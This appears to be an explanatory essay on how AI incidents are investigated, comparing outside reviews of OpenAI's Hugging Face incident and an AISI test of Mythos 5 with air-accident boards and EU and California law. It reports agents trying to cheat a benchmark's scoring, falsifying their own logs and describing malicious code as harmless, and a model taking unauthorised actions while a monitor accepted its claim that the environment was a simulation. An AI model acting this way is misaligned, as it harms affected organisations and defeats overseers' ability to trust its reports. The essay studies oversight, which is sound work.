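OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also allowed an investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, who published a separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

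According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a security benchmark. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated from outside the company, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark scored their work so that they could cheat it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, which gave them a reason to look for other ways to pass. Hiding the answers more carefully would not remove that reason.

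The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two but invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning included. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own systems. The company's investigation process and planned remedies were also out of scope. A researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they worked together, but the investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope too. They also could not question the prototype, which made up about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

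| Question | Air accident | Company audit | OpenAI's July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records? | The Board, which can subpoena them | The company, which opens them to the auditor | OpenAI, which supplied copies |
| Who chooses what to examine? | The Board | The auditor, under public standards | The outsiders, within dates set by OpenAI and seven questions |
| Who writes the finding? | The Board | The auditor, on accounts the company wrote | OpenAI and the outsiders, in separate reports |
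| Who can publish a dissent? | Board members and the parties | The auditor | The outsiders, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious. Unlike an aircraft with its flight recorder, an AI agent may be able to edit its own log, so someone has to protect the log from the agent as well as from the company.

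The investigators also had more material than they could read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh. Nobody gave the same transcripts to an unrelated model, so the leniency may be a general habit of charitable reading rather than favouritism. The investigators warned that it could have made their report too lenient towards the agents.

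The investigators also had a stake. METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from about $400,000 in free use of its models, but it needs companies to keep inviting it in, so it may fear losing access as an auditor may fear losing a fee. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from admitting investigators in future had affected their decisions on drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

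A separate case shows the advantage of an outsider with its own records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5 itself when the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. AISI was not neutral about the incident as a whole, since it had deliberately left internet access on, but it did not have to rely on Anthropic for the facts.

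### Models that help to assess themselves

Developers also judge their models before anything has gone wrong, and the models increasingly help. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document published with the model) that its staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, but did not think this had posed a significant risk. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk of misalignment.

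A model's review may catch a gap that the staff overlooked, but one model can also accept another's faulty reasoning. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

Outside reviews of these reports have become more thorough. In October 2025 METR judged that parts of Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models might be overconfident. In its March review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests would detect misalignment, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes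 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers.

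METR was still able to disagree publicly with part of the August report's assessment of the risk that AI might automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers know that METR and Anthropic disagree, but cannot see much of the evidence that would help them decide who is right.

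Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would still fail the test the law sets for accountants, citing METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The second objection seems more serious, because METR could keep staff with close ties off an investigation but cannot stop a company from ending one.

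### What the law requires after an incident

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents, and to report them, with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the accompanying code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a developer must submit a first report within two days for such a disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The developer must also analyse the root cause, so the first explanation of an incident comes from the company that may be responsible for it.

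California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify, and the developer is the first to decide whether it does.

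Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

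The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. OpenAI has also sent the Commission a report about an earlier incident in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German* (2026) describes thousands of agents allegedly taking control of a German website in that incident.

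The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, powers that METR lacks. But unlike an accident board, it enforces the rules it would be examining, so it has a reason to overlook a gap in them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, so the company's lawyers will want to check every statement about the cause. Neither the EU nor California has a separate body that explains AI incidents without also deciding whom to punish.

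### Using what insiders know

Companies can object that outsiders do not understand their systems well enough to explain a failure. The six days at OpenAI lend this some support, since the investigators misunderstood parts of the data until staff clarified them. The reasoning behind the party system is that insiders should help establish the facts because they know the system best, but someone else should decide what the facts mean.

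For an AI incident, this would mean the developer's engineers retrieve the logs, explain the training and help rerun the failure. The investigators would choose which explanations to test and write the finding. METR's list of what investigators would need, as summarised by The Decoder, includes the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The companies could still submit their own explanations, which everyone could read alongside the investigators' report.

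This would be expensive and slow. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Investigators also need enough expertise to notice when an insider's explanation is incomplete, and most people with that expertise work for the companies or know people who do. If investigators use the developer's model to read the transcripts, it may judge related models too leniently, but to use another company's model they may have to send confidential transcripts to a rival.

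Air accident investigators also benefit from conflict between the parties. Boeing and the pilots' union each had every reason to look for faults in the other's explanation. The outside investigation at OpenAI received staff and records only from the company. Hugging Face had its own logs and an interest in showing what OpenAI should have prevented, just as Irregular has an interest in showing which of the mistakes in its tests were Anthropic's. Admitting such organisations as parties would give investigators facts that the developer did not select, although each would also bring its own interests and more confidential material to protect.
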